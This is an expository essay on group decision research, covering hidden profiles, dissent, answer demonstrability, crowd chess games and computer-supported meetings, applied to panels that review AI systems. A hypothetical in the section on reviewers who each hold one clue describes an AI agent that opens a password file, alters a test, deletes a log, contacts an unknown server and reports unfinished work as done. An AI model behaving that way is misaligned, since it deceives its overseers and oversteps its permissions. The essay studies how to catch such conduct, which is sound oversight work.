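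But a group can spend most of its time on shared facts and still succeed, as long as the unshared facts come out. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about shared facts, yet only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Lu and colleagues' analysis points the same way. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that in this analysis, decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of the unshared information groups covered and 0.25 with how far they concentrated on it. *Process gains in group decision making* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) likewise concludes that the harm comes from pooling too little information rather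 than from favoring shared facts.

Sharing all the facts does not solve the problem either, because people become attached to their first preference. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave individuals some facts about job candidates, then had them read the record of a discussion in which all the facts came out. Most participants whose first set of facts had been misleading still failed to identify the best candidate. Nicholson and colleagues cite a later calculation that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged everything.

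People make worse decisions when they learn what others in their group prefer. In a 2010 study that Nicholson and colleagues describe, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave some people invented information about the other members' preferences. Of these people, 28% solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of those who knew nobody's preference, even when one of the invented preferences was for the best option. Among groups that met face to face, 40% succeeded when they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% when they started with preferences. Many committees also start by asking everyone what they prefer.

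In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes suspected a simpler cause. Earlier participants might not have agreed on what counted as a good candidate, or might not have tried hard enough. So they paid every member a dollar for each positive rating of the chosen candidate and deducted 50 cents for each negative one. Only two of the 18 groups that had to rely on memory found the best candidate, compared with all 12 groups that could bring their notes into the discussion.

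The students remembered only about a third of what they had read, far too little to solve the problem reliably. In a second experiment, Lightle and colleagues cut the number of facts per candidate from 16 to seven, and students recalled 85% correctly. 78% of the groups should have found the best candidate if they had pooled everything they remembered and made no mistakes. Only 35% did, even though their members had good reason to cooperate and wrote nearly everything down.

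Much of the shortfall came from students misremembering facts. They got about 13% of them wrong, for example by recalling a negative rating as positive. Groups corrected 88% of the errors about shared facts because other members had read the same facts, but nobody could correct an error about a fact that only one person had read. In a hidden profile, the shared facts favor the wrong option, so correcting errors about them helps that option win. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded about 67% of the time if they had corrected errors about private facts as well as they corrected errors about shared ones.

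Notes solved the problem completely for Lightle and colleagues' groups, while most of Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's readers failed even with a full record in front of them. This is probably because Lightle and colleagues had fixed the value of every fact, so a group with complete notes only had to add up the values. Real evidence needs interpretation, and people interpret it in favor of what they already believe. Notes would help a review panel remember the evidence, but they would not stop its members from explaining away an awkward finding.

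### Real and assigned dissent

Disagreement gives a group a reason to look for facts it would otherwise leave out. Nicholson and colleagues list minority dissent among the few measures that have improved both information sharing and decisions. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, all seven groups that chose the best candidate even though the facts were divided among their members started with at least two members who favored him. Six of Coffeng and colleagues' boards abandoned their initial majority's choice, and four of those six chose the candidate the lone dissenter had preferred.

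Disagreement alone is not enough, however, because someone has to suspect the right answer. Stasser and Titus gave some groups facts that split their members between the two weaker candidates, expecting the conflict to bring out the case for A. Of those groups, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of groups whose facts all pointed toward one weaker candidate. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result does not support the idea that any disagreement helps.

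If nobody disagrees, an organizer can appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against the group's favored option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. They warn that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. In a related procedure, each member argues for a different option. Nicholson and colleagues report that in one experiment this brought out more unshared facts but did not improve the decisions.

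Coffeng and colleagues tested both that procedure and a table of pros and cons. Three of the 21 groups that used one of them chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that used neither. With so few groups, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Members who used a procedure nevertheless felt they had weighed the pros and cons better. An appointed dissenter may have read the same facts as everyone else, whereas a genuine one usually has a reason to disagree, perhaps a fact the others lack, and still holds that view after the meeting.

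Other changes take less effort than maintaining a standing opponent. Nicholson and colleagues cite experiments in which groups did better when they had to rank all the options, when they knew who was informed about what, or when they valued critical thinking over consensus. Their own exercise, in which groups imagined that their decision had failed and explained why, also improved information exchange and decisions. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies in *Information Sharing and Team Performance* and found that structured discussion and cooperation increased information sharing. They also found that teams shared less when their members knew different things, even though those teams most needed to share.

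### What seeking agreement is good for

Groups also have good reasons to discuss facts they share and look for agreement. A claim that only one person can vouch for is more likely to be wrong, and in Lightle and colleagues' study, groups corrected most errors about shared facts by discussing them. In Stasser and Titus's study, discussion helped when everyone had all the facts, raising the share of members who preferred the best candidate from 67% to 85%. Following the majority is usually sensible, but experimenters design hidden profiles so that it fails.

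Even in hidden profiles, meeting can be better than voting. In Lightle and colleagues' second experiment, only about 5% of students preferred the best candidate before the discussion, but 35% of groups chose that candidate. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt also found that groups outperformed their members' earlier decisions. A vote before the discussion would nearly always have given the wrong answer here, so the improvement is a process gain.

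Agreement also helps after the decision. Nicholson and colleagues note that people regard group decisions as more legitimate, commit to them more and carry them out better. A panel that finds a fault in an AI system may need engineers and managers to accept the finding before anyone fixes it. But agreement can hide conflicts of interest, for example when some reviewers work for a company that wants to release the system. *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* compared groups with information markets, in which people trade on what they think the answer is. Groups solved more hidden profiles when there were no conflicts of interest, and markets did better when there were. Participants trusted groups more than markets to solve them.

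### When each reviewer holds one clue

Suppose five people review the work of an AI agent. All have read its summary and seen that its tests pass. Each has also noticed a different odd thing: the agent opened a password file, changed a test, deleted a log, contacted an unfamiliar server, or reported an unfinished step as done. Each event has an innocent explanation.

Before considering the clues, the reviewers put the chance that the agent is misbehaving at 1%. Suppose each reviewer has one clue, each clue is four times as likely if the agent is misbehaving as if it isn't, and the clues are otherwise unrelated. One clue raises the probability to about 4%, so every reviewer leans toward approval, and so does any average of their opinions. All five clues together raise it to 4⁵/(4⁵ + 99), or about 91%. If two reviewers keep quiet or misremember what they saw, the remaining three clues raise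 it to only about 39%.

The shared evidence in this case comes largely from the agent, which wrote the summary everyone read. An opening vote would show five people ready to approve and give each of them a reason to drop a minor worry. A devil's advocate who knew only one of the clues would have little evidence to use. The panel would do better to have every reviewer list odd events in writing, with the original logs attached, before anyone gives a verdict. Lightle and colleagues recommend some duplication of effort, so a second reviewer should then check each entry. That way, someone can correct a mistake about a fact that only one reviewer would otherwise know.

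The list should include events that the reviewers do not consider worrying. In *Modelling the prevalence of hidden profiles with complex argument structures*, Siebe (2024) used simulations to show that hidden profiles can also arise from how arguments connect, even when members have no information in common. A deleted log may look like routine tidying until someone learns that the agent contacted an unfamiliar server in the same minute. Asking for everything odd will produce more false alarms, which will take time to rule out.

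If reviewers behave like the readers in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's study, those who already lean toward approval will also judge the completed list poorly. The panel could give the list to someone competent who has not yet formed an opinion. In Coffeng and colleagues' study, the eight board members who saw all the facts from the start found the right candidate without needing a discussion.

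## When a group recognizes an answer better than its own

A reviewer who would never have found a gap in a proof may see it at once when a colleague points it out. A panel can therefore supervise work its members could not have done themselves, as long as they recognize a right answer or a valid objection when they hear one. Groups recognize these well on some kinds of question and badly on others.

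### What makes an answer demonstrable

Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, placed group tasks on a range from *intellective* to *judgmental*. An intellective task, such as an algebra problem, has an answer that people can show to be correct. A judgmental task, such as awarding a prize for the best painting, has no such answer, because the committee members have to decide for themselves whether originality matters more than technical difficulty. Some tasks are a mixture, such as finding a rule behind a set of scientific observations. Scientists can show that a proposed rule is wrong if it conflicts with the evidence, but if several rules fit, they can't show from that evidence which one is right.

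*Demonstrability* is how far someone who has the correct answer can show that it is correct to people who did not find it. It depends on four conditions, according to Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks*:

1. The members agree on a system of concepts for solving the problem.
2. They have enough information to solve it within that system.
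3. Members who cannot solve it know enough to recognize a correct solution when someone else proposes it.
4. Members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution.

Finding the area of a circle with a radius of 5 meets all four conditions in most groups. Someone who has forgotten the formula can still follow a colleague who multiplies 25 by 3.14 and gets 78.5. A single equation with two unknowns does not meet all four, because it gives too little information for even good mathematicians to solve it.

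A capable AI system can usually explain its answer at any length, so review is more likely to fail because the reviewers don't know enough. A correct proof may be demonstrable to five specialists but not to five engineers. Laughlin and Ellis were concerned with correct answers, but an overseer needs wrong answers to be hard to pass off as correct. Reviewers can follow a fluent explanation without checking any of it.

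Bonner, Meikle and colleagues argue in *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams* that the original account of demonstrability does not suit lasting workplace teams whose members differ in expertise and work on complex tasks. People may also have reasons not to recognize a good answer. In the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), Meikle gives the example of someone who cares more about pleasing the boss than about being right.

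### How members' views become a group's answer

James Davis gave researchers a way to study this in *Group decision and social interaction* (1973). A *social decision scheme* is a rule that takes the members' preferences before a discussion and gives the probability of each possible group decision. Researchers work out what several schemes predict and see which prediction comes closest to what real groups decide. Three schemes matter most here:

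- Under *truth wins*, the group adopts the correct answer if at least one member has it.
- Under *truth supported wins*, at least two members must have it, because a lone member cannot convince the others.
- Under *majority rule*, more than half must have it.

If exactly one member of a five-person group is correct, the group is right under truth wins and wrong under truth supported wins. It is also wrong under majority rule if the other four agree. If those four all give different wrong answers, there is no majority and the scheme needs a further rule, such as picking one member's answer at random, which would give the correct answer a 20% chance.

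Suppose an AI system's proof contains a flaw, and each of five reviewers, working alone, has an independent 20% chance of finding it. Those who miss it think the proof is sound.

| Reviewers who found the flaw | How often this happens | Truth wins | Truth supported wins | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 41% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
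| Three or more | 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that the panel rejects the proof | | 67% | 26% | 6% |

The same five reviewers are about eleven times as likely to reject the flawed proof under truth wins as under majority rule. With 11 reviewers, the chance of rejecting the proof rises to 91% under truth wins and 68% under truth supported wins, but falls to about 1% under majority rule.

Assuming that truth wins is optimistic for a review panel, because members must drop mistaken objections as readily as they accept valid ones. That is realistic only if the objector can point to the exact line that fails and the others can check it.

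### Groups against their best member

In 1955 Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon pointed out that a group may solve more problems than an individual just because it is more likely to include someone who can solve them. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of several independent reviewers catches a flaw. Truth wins predicts that groups will perform at this *Lorge-Solomon baseline*. If five people can each solve 20% of problems, they should solve 67% together. Groups of five that solve 50% do far better than their average member, but at least a quarter of the groups that included a solver failed to use that person's answer. Groups show a process gain only if they solve more than 67%.

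Laughlin and colleagues found a task on which groups do outperform the best individuals, described in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). A random code assigns the letters A to J to the digits 0 to 9, and the solvers must work it out in as few trials as possible. On each trial they propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters, such as DG. Two different digits add up to at most 17, so D must stand for 1, and anyone in the group can check that reasoning. The solvers then guess part of the code and learn whether they are right.

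Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. They also proposed more complex equations, so they were doing more than recognizing the answer of whoever was ahead. Scientific American reported that pairs only matched two people working separately, and that groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. In a different laboratory, Wiley and Jensen (2006, *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*) found that groups of three also beat the best individuals on similar puzzles.

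These puzzles are close to ideal for groups because the solvers all know the rules of arithmetic, they can always request more information, and the experimenter corrects every wrong guess. People who review the work of a stronger AI system seldom have anyone to correct their mistakes.

Groups do less well when part of the task is judgmental. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, people had to work out a hidden rule from examples, either in groups of four or as four separate individuals. The groups performed like the second-best of the four individuals at proposing the correct rule, and like the best at avoiding rules that contradicted the evidence. This difference fits Laughlin's range, because a member can demonstrate that a rule conflicts with an example but often cannot demonstrate that a rule is correct. The result is mildly encouraging for oversight, since much of that job is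 rejecting errors.

The broadest comparison so far is *The Task Space*, which Xinlan Emily Hu and four colleagues published in 2026. They had 1,231 people work on 20 different tasks, alone or in groups of three or six, at three levels of complexity. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat the best of an equal number of people working alone on only five. Depending on the task and its difficulty, the groups' results ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better.

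To explain these differences, Hu and colleagues had other people rate the tasks on features such as whether a solution could be verified and whether others would accept a correct answer without dispute. They fitted a statistical model to 15 of the tasks and used it to predict the results on the remaining five. Ratings of demonstrable correctness were the most useful predictor. Groups did better when those ratings were high and worse when it was uncertain whether a solution would work. Their advantage was among the largest on unscrambling words and among the smallest on moral reasoning.

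Groups beat their best member at only one of two creative tasks, constructing words from a set of letters, where everyone can see whether a word is valid. In the other, writing advertisements, members got caught up in discussing whether an advertisement was appealing. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton that bringing different perspectives together is inefficient and can lead to conflict, although people often expect it to make groups best at ambiguous problems.

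A group that has a correct answer may still fail to recognize it. In one of the tasks, which was to find the best assignment of students to rooms under a set of constraints, groups did better than the average individual but not better than the best one. Checking that an assignment obeys the constraints is easy, but showing that no better assignment exists is much harder. Reviewers of an AI system's plan can face the same problem, since they may be able to confirm that the plan works but not whether the system held back a better one.

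Hu and colleagues did not vary demonstrability while holding the rest of the task constant, and 20 short laboratory tasks are a small sample. One memory task, which a standard classification counts as a judgment task, went against the pattern and gave groups their second-largest advantage over their best member. A group that beats its best member may also still do worse than a nominal group. When asked for ways to sort foods into categories, groups produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, which may be fewer than three or six people would produce separately.

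An experiment on numerical estimates came closer to changing demonstrability itself. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes how researchers showed groups a video telling them either to share their initial estimates or to break the question into smaller ones and calculate the answer. The groups that calculated made modestly smaller errors, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who used the method on their own did not get the same benefit. One plausible reason is that group members can check each other's calculations for mistakes, which they can't do with a bare number.

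### Whether some groups are generally more intelligent

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call this pattern general intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues claimed in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010) that groups have something similar, which they called the *c factor*. If they are right, an organizer could test panels on a few short tasks and choose one that would probably do well on other tasks.

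Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five. The groups solved puzzles, negotiated, brainstormed and made moral decisions, and those that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. This general ability was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to the intelligence of the smartest member. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and shared speaking turns more equally, and when they included more women.

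Critics disputed both the factor and its independence from individual ability. In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed earlier data and found little support for a single factor. That year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies in which individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined data from more than 1,300 groups and again found a general factor, which depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill. Baltzersen (2022), in *Collaborative Problem Solving*, calls a general group ability the most important finding in the field. But a review of 21 studies by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, which *The Task Space* cites, found collective intelligence only on well-structured tasks (roughly, those with a verifiable solution and a reliable way to reach it).

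The dispute has limited relevance to oversight because the c factor compares groups with other groups. A panel could have the highest score and still do worse than its own best member or the AI system it supervises.

### Crowds against chess champions

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, nearly all of them weaker than he was, who chose each move by vote. Microsoft hosted the game and feared a farce, because Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a voting crowd in 1996. It therefore slowed the game to one move a day, opened a discussion forum and recruited four young players to recommend moves.

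One of the four advisers was Irina Krush, who was 15. She collected the forum's suggestions and refutations in a single tree of variations and kept it up to date, so voters could see why a move was good and where the alternatives failed. On move 18, the three other advisers recommended the same move. The voters chose the one in Krush's analysis instead, by 43% to 35%.

Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but later computer analysis showed that the game was still a theoretical draw after move 50. By then few pieces remained, and the chess programs of 1999 were useless in this kind of position. On move 54, each of the three other advisers recommended a move that would have kept the draw. The voters followed Krush, whose recommendations they had adopted on every move from the 10th to the 50th, and her move lost. The group had been offered the right answer, but nobody could demonstrate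 that it was right, so voters relied on the adviser who had earned their trust.

Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, played a similar game from April to May 2025. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that more than 143,000 people took part and that the game ended in a draw. Five coaches advised the crowd, which posted more than 30,000 comments and cast 508,000 votes. That was roughly 16,000 votes per move, so most participants sat out most moves. On the fifth move, 35% voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and the sound alternative won by only 700 votes. The starting position was partly random (The Week in Chess, *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, 2025), so neither side could rely much on memorized openings.

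Crowds have done worse in other matches. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* lists a win for Viswanathan Anand over about 70,000 players in 2024 and one for Carlsen over a Norwegian crowd in 2014. Carlsen also drew with an online crowd in 2002, but he was only 11. Including the games of 1996, 1999 and 2025, crowds lost four of these six games and drew two.

It is hard to say how much the voting contributed to the draws or to the long resistance to Kasparov. In 1999 the crowd had help from chess programs and a group of Russian grandmasters, but Kasparov was reading its forum and knew its plans. By 2025 chess programs had long been stronger than any human, and a few voters who consulted one could have guided the rest. A crowd that simply deferred to the program, as in the earlier baseline, would probably have done at least as well against Carlsen.

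### Answers an AI can demonstrate and answers it can only argue for

If these findings carry over to oversight, a panel should recognize an AI system's correct answer when someone can demonstrate that it is right, and miss it when the answer is supported only by argument. Suppose a system proposes factors for a very large number. No reviewer could have found them, but anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying. A proof that a computer program has checked line by line is similar, provided that reviewers can tell whether it proves the theorem they wanted. Now suppose the system recommends a pension reform. The reviewers can only weigh its arguments, and a system that outperforms all of them is likely to argue better than any of them. Discussion will then tend to end with the majority's view or the most trusted member's, as it did on move 54.

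Even when nobody can demonstrate that an answer is correct, someone can often demonstrate a flaw in it. No one can prove in advance that a hospital's evacuation plan will work, but a nurse can show that it sends two wards down the same narrow staircase. A panel should therefore be better at rejecting bad answers than at certifying good ones, because an answer with no demonstrable flaw may still have a flaw that nobody can demonstrate. It also makes sense to ask reviewers for specific, checkable objections rather than overall verdicts.

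Other flaws can be demonstrated only to specialists. If a panel's only cryptographer finds a weakness that the other members cannot follow, the panel can do no better than "truth supported wins", in which a correct answer prevails only if another member supports it. The objection fails because no one else can confirm it. A second cryptographer might therefore be worth adding even if they find nothing new, because they could confirm what the first one found.

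## What computer-supported meetings changed

In an ordinary meeting, a specialist may not get to raise an objection because someone else is talking, and the panel can't confirm an objection it hasn't heard. From the 1980s on, researchers tried to solve this problem with group support systems (GSS), which gave everyone in the room a networked computer so that members could all write at once and read one another's comments on their own screens. Researchers at the University of Arizona built six generations of this software in about a dozen years and used it in more than 4,000 projects.

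### A session in the Arizona meeting rooms

*An Evaluation of Electronic Meeting Systems to Support Strategic Management* (Dennis, Tyran and colleagues, 1990) describes the two rooms where groups used GroupSystems, the Arizona software. The smaller room had a U-shaped table for 16 people. The larger one had 24 computers in two tiered rows and could seat 48. A facilitator ran the software from a separate console, and a large screen at the front showed the group's work.

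One of the 17 organizations they followed was a hospital, whose 16 administrators spent two days there planning strategy. A session with the tools they used went roughly like this:

1. Before the meeting, the group's leader and the facilitator agree on its aims and agenda, which usually takes one to three hours.
2. The facilitator asks a question, and everyone types comments at the same time without signing them. The software divides the meeting into several simultaneous discussions, so that the group does not get stuck on one line of thought.
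3. Each member picks out topics that deserve more attention. The group then discusses these aloud while someone merges the overlapping ones on the large screen.
4. Members rank or rate the remaining items by secret ballot. The software displays the results as a table or graph, and the group discusses them.
5. The group keeps an electronic transcript of everything its members typed.

The designers had a particular loss in mind for each feature:

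| Feature | Loss it should reduce |
|---|---|
| Typing in parallel | Waiting for a turn, or one member dominating |
| Shared written record | Forgetting or missing what others said |
| Unsigned comments | Fear of criticism and pressure to conform |
| Several discussions at once | Everyone following the same line of thought |
| Agenda and facilitator | Deciding too early or overlooking relevant facts |
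| Planning models and stored documents | Analyzing the problem incompletely |

Some of these features also create problems. People type more slowly than they speak, and text lacks the tone of voice that helps when members understand a question differently. Thirty people typing at once can write more than anyone can read. Grisé and Gallupe (1999), in *Information Overload*, studied the step after brainstorming, when a group has to organize a long list of ideas, possibly more than it can handle.

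Group support systems also differ in how much they do, and *The Minnesota GDSS Research Project* (DeSanctis, Poole and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes three levels. Level 1 systems help members communicate, with idea lists, comments and votes. Level 2 systems add decision aids that would take a group too long to work through by hand. Level 3 systems take over part of the facilitator's job by guiding the group through the process. If a panel had to choose among three AI-written programs for a hospital, a level 1 system would collect the reviewers' comments and count their votes. A level 2 system could also have them score each program on safety, cost and ease of use, then recalculate the ranking with safety counting double.

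### Brainstorming at the keyboard

Typing in parallel removes production blocking, the loss that comes from waiting to speak. In a one-hour meeting with equal speaking time, four people can each talk for 15 minutes, but 16 people get less than four minutes each. If they type instead, all 16 can contribute for the whole hour.

*Advanced Group Support Systems and Facilities* (Noor and Malone, 1999) includes a talk by Alan Dennis, who had worked on the Arizona software. He summarized a *meta-analysis*, a statistical combination of many studies. Groups using a group support system (GSS) scored 0.78 standard deviations higher on the number and quality of their ideas than groups without one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average supported group did better than about 78% of unsupported groups.

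Most of those unsupported groups were people talking to one another, which is a weak baseline for brainstorming. Members of a nominal group work separately, so they do not have to wait either, and they spend no time reading other people's ideas. Electronic brainstorming therefore beats a nominal group only if those ideas prompt enough new ones to make up for the reading time.

Pinsonneault, Barki and colleagues (1999), in *Electronic Brainstorming*, concluded that groups brainstorming through software do not outperform nominal groups, whose members work alone and have their ideas pooled afterward. They compared nominal groups, groups that talked, and electronic groups with and without anonymity. They included conditions that they expected to favor the software, such as socially sensitive topics. Overall, nominal groups produced significantly more than groups using any of the other three methods.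 Even in the conditions chosen to favor the software, they did at least as well as the electronic groups. The researchers called the popularity of group brainstorming an "illusion of productivity". They suspected that other researchers shared the illusion when they measured success by asking participants how productive they felt.

In *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming* (1999), Dennis and Joseph Valacich agreed that the benefits are an illusion for small groups, whose members might do better working separately. But they maintained that for large groups, which they put at nine or more members, electronic brainstorming clearly beats both talking and working separately. Part of their evidence came from two concurrent experiments that Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues reported in *Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size* (1992). In one, 120 undergraduates worked in groups of two, four or six,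 so it provides no direct evidence about groups of nine or more. Pinsonneault and colleagues replied in *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* (1999) that neither theory nor the existing experiments established an advantage for large groups.

Both sides' conclusions support having a panel of five search for flaws separately. A shared screen might help a panel of 15, but the evidence for that is disputed.

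### Which decisions improved

Software improved decisions much less reliably than it improved lists of ideas. Across all the experiments in Dennis's analysis, groups with a GSS made decisions as good as those of groups without one, but took longer. The results varied widely, so Dennis divided the experiments by who had used the software and how. The table compares groups with a GSS to groups without one, and a dash means that Dennis named no effect.

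| Groups using a GSS | Ideas | Decisions | Time | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Better | No difference | Longer | No difference |
| In one room at the same time | Better | Better | Longer | – |
| In different places or at different times | – | Worse | – | – |
| Small groups | Better | – | Longer | Lower |
| Large groups | Better | – | No difference | Higher |
| Process fits the task | Better | Better | – | – |
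| Process does not fit the task | Better | – | Longer | Lower |

Dennis counted a process as fitting a decision task if members both typed and talked, then formally voted on or rated the options. Typing alone was enough for generating ideas. Groups that were new to the software or the task made better decisions with a facilitator. Dennis advised people to generate ideas electronically from wherever they were, but to meet in person for critical decisions. A review panel could do the same by collecting possible flaws online and meeting in person to decide which ones are real.

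An earlier meta-analysis by Dennis, Haley and Vandenberg (1996), *A Meta-Analysis of Effectiveness, Efficiency, and Participant Satisfaction in Group Support Systems*, found that the software generally improved decisions. It covered only face-to-face groups. The later analysis also included dispersed groups, whose decisions were worse, and this probably accounts for much of the difference in results. In the 1996 analysis, large groups benefited significantly more than small ones, for which the software had few benefits.

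In 2001, Dennis, Barbara Wixom and Robert Vandenberg turned these patterns into the *fit-appropriation model*, in which results depend on fit and appropriation. *Fit* is the match between the task and the kind of support a group chooses. *Appropriation* is how the group uses that support, which training, facilitators and software restrictions can improve. In past experiments with both good fit and support for appropriation, groups with a GSS produced more ideas, took less time and were more satisfied than groups without one. Fit mattered most for ideas and decision quality, while support for appropriation mattered most for time and satisfaction.

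The model makes sense of a confusing set of results. But Dennis and colleagues developed it to interpret published experiments, and finding categories that make old results look consistent is easier than predicting new ones. A panel still loses little by following the model's advice to try a tool on a practice case first.

### Why the reviews disagree

Other reviews were less favorable. Fjermestad and Hiltz (1998), in *An Assessment of Group Support Systems Experimental Research*, examined about 200 experiments and 1,582 hypotheses. When experimenters compared group support systems with face-to-face methods, the most common result was "no difference", and only 16.6% of results favored the software. Fjermestad (2004), in *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research*, examined 145 experiments and again found "no difference" most often, with 29.2% of results favoring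 the software. The figure was 39.6% for groups generating ideas in a special meeting room.

Counts like these make the software look worse than it is, because small experiments often miss real effects. Suppose a GSS improves results by 0.78 standard deviations, and an experimenter compares ten groups that use it with ten that don't. The difference will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only about 38% of the time. For an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, that falls to about 9%. "No difference" would be the most common result in both cases. But if the software had no effect, only two or three experiments in a hundred would significantly favor it by chance. The counts are therefore compatible with a moderate average benefit, or with a large benefit in some settings and none in others.

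Reviewers also put different systems into the same category. *The effects of electronic meetings on group processes and outcomes* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1990) separated decision aids from communication aids in 28 studies. Both kinds increased participation, depth of analysis and decision quality. But decision aids shortened the time to a decision and raised members' confidence in it, whereas communication aids did the opposite. If a review mixes the two, its average effect on time or confidence depends on how many studies of each it includes. *Investigating the Moderators of the Group Support Systems Use with Meta-Analysis* (Dennis and Wixom, 2001) likewise found that level 2 tools led to better decisions than level 1 tools but not to more ideas.

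The groups studied also differed in where their members sat. In 1992, Poppy McLeod reported that groups using a GSS made better decisions and participated more equally. In 2002, Boris Baltes and colleagues concluded that teams communicating by computer made worse decisions than teams meeting face to face. Both findings can be true if computers help people who can also talk and hurt people who can only type, as Dennis's results suggest. Dennis and Wixom also found lower decision quality in virtual teams.

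Fjermestad, however, found that 46.4% of results favored the computer when groups worked on decision tasks by exchanging messages at different times. That count covers many outcomes besides decision quality, so it does not directly contradict the other findings. Still, these reviews do not show that a dispersed panel always does worse.

### The computer or the procedure

A group with a GSS has computers, but it also has an agenda, a list of ideas and a formal vote, all of which any group can have on paper. To find out which part helps, DeSanctis and colleagues at the University of Minnesota compared groups that used the software, groups that followed the same procedure by hand, and groups that received only the task.

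Much of the benefit came from the meeting procedure, which groups could also follow on paper. In one task that the researchers used repeatedly, groups divided a sum of money among six projects that appealed to different values. The task had no correct answer, so the researchers measured how much closer members came to agreeing. Groups that used either the software or the paper procedure moved further toward agreement than groups that used neither. The software had an advantage over paper only when members disagreed strongly at the start.

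On a task with measurable performance, groups using level 1 software found better solutions to complex problems than groups using paper, but not necessarily to simple ones. The software groups spent much of their time discussing how to use the system, while the paper groups discussed ideas more critically. The software groups were also generally less satisfied with how they had reached their decisions.

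Groups using the software also had more open conflict. DeSanctis and colleagues think this was probably because the software drew attention to disagreements by displaying everyone's ratings. That could help a review panel, provided its members then work out who is right. Groups with level 2 tools did this better than groups with level 1 tools. Among groups with the same software, those that used it to open up discussion did as well as effective paper groups or better, while those that mechanically followed its steps did worse.

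An organizer without special software can get part of the benefit of a computer-supported meeting from a written list, a fixed agenda and a ballot. Computers help most when the group is large, the problem is complex or the calculation is too long to do by hand.

### Reports from organizations

Companies and government agencies reported much better results than laboratories did. *Case and field studies of group support systems* (2000) covers 38 studies and reports that the software improved performance in 91.5% of cases. *Field study into the organizational application of group support systems* reports that the software raised productivity by 55% in a large insurance firm. At the meeting recorded by Noor and Malone, Robert Briggs, who headed product management at the company that sold GroupSystems, described 30 teams solving quality problems on the factory floor at an IBM plant in Owego, New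 York. He said that with GroupSystems the teams used half as much labor as before and finished in 90% fewer calendar days, and that six other IBM sites did slightly better.

There are good reasons to expect larger gains outside the laboratory. Dennis, Nunamaker and Vogel (1989), in *GDSS laboratory experiments and field studies*, had already warned that experimental sessions differed from business sessions in important ways. Typical experiments used small groups of equals, whereas the 17 organizations that Dennis, Tyran and colleagues followed sent between 11 and 29 people who knew different things and often came from several levels of a hierarchy. Most of these groups met to share information rather than to make a decision.

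Real projects also last longer. Most of the experiments in Dennis's meta-analysis took half a day or less, so learning the software took up much of the time. Dennis had also studied 18 US Defense Department task forces whose projects would take at least five days, and the software cut that time by 75%. But in a hospital, project teams that used a GSS over seven weeks spent more time in meetings and produced better work than teams without one.

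The field reports are also weaker evidence. Dennis, Tyran and colleagues had no comparison groups of their own, and organizations had chosen to use the software. The leaders gave the software an average of 4.24 overall on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no different from a manual process. Dennis, Tyran and colleagues compared their answers with an average of 3.65 from an older survey, but its respondents had been comparing their current planning system with their previous one. Even in this comparison, the software scored significantly higher at the usual 5% level on only five of 12 specific abilities, including generating ideas and passing line managers' concerns upward.

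One case shows how hard such stories are to interpret. An industry association's committee spent two days writing a mission statement without the software, and the association's board rejected it as too narrow. The next year, the committee used GroupSystems and wrote a statement in less than two hours, which the board accepted. The software may have helped, but the committee also knew by then what the board disliked. The committee's leader nevertheless gave the electronic process one of the lowest ratings of the 17, partly because members had challenged the agenda.

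Dennis's meta-analysis included only studies that compared groups with and without the software. Among these, the field studies did not differ significantly from the laboratory studies. There were few field studies, so the analysis could have missed a real difference, but the result suggests that some of the contrast between field and laboratory findings comes from missing comparison groups rather than from the setting.

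### Why the rooms fell out of use

People did not always want to keep using software that helped them. DeSanctis and colleagues followed eight student groups through eight meetings each. Three groups adopted the system enthusiastically, four greatly reduced their use after the third or fourth meeting, and one rejected it from the start. Small groups had the least to gain, and they had to learn new ways of doing things they could already do, such as listing ideas and voting.

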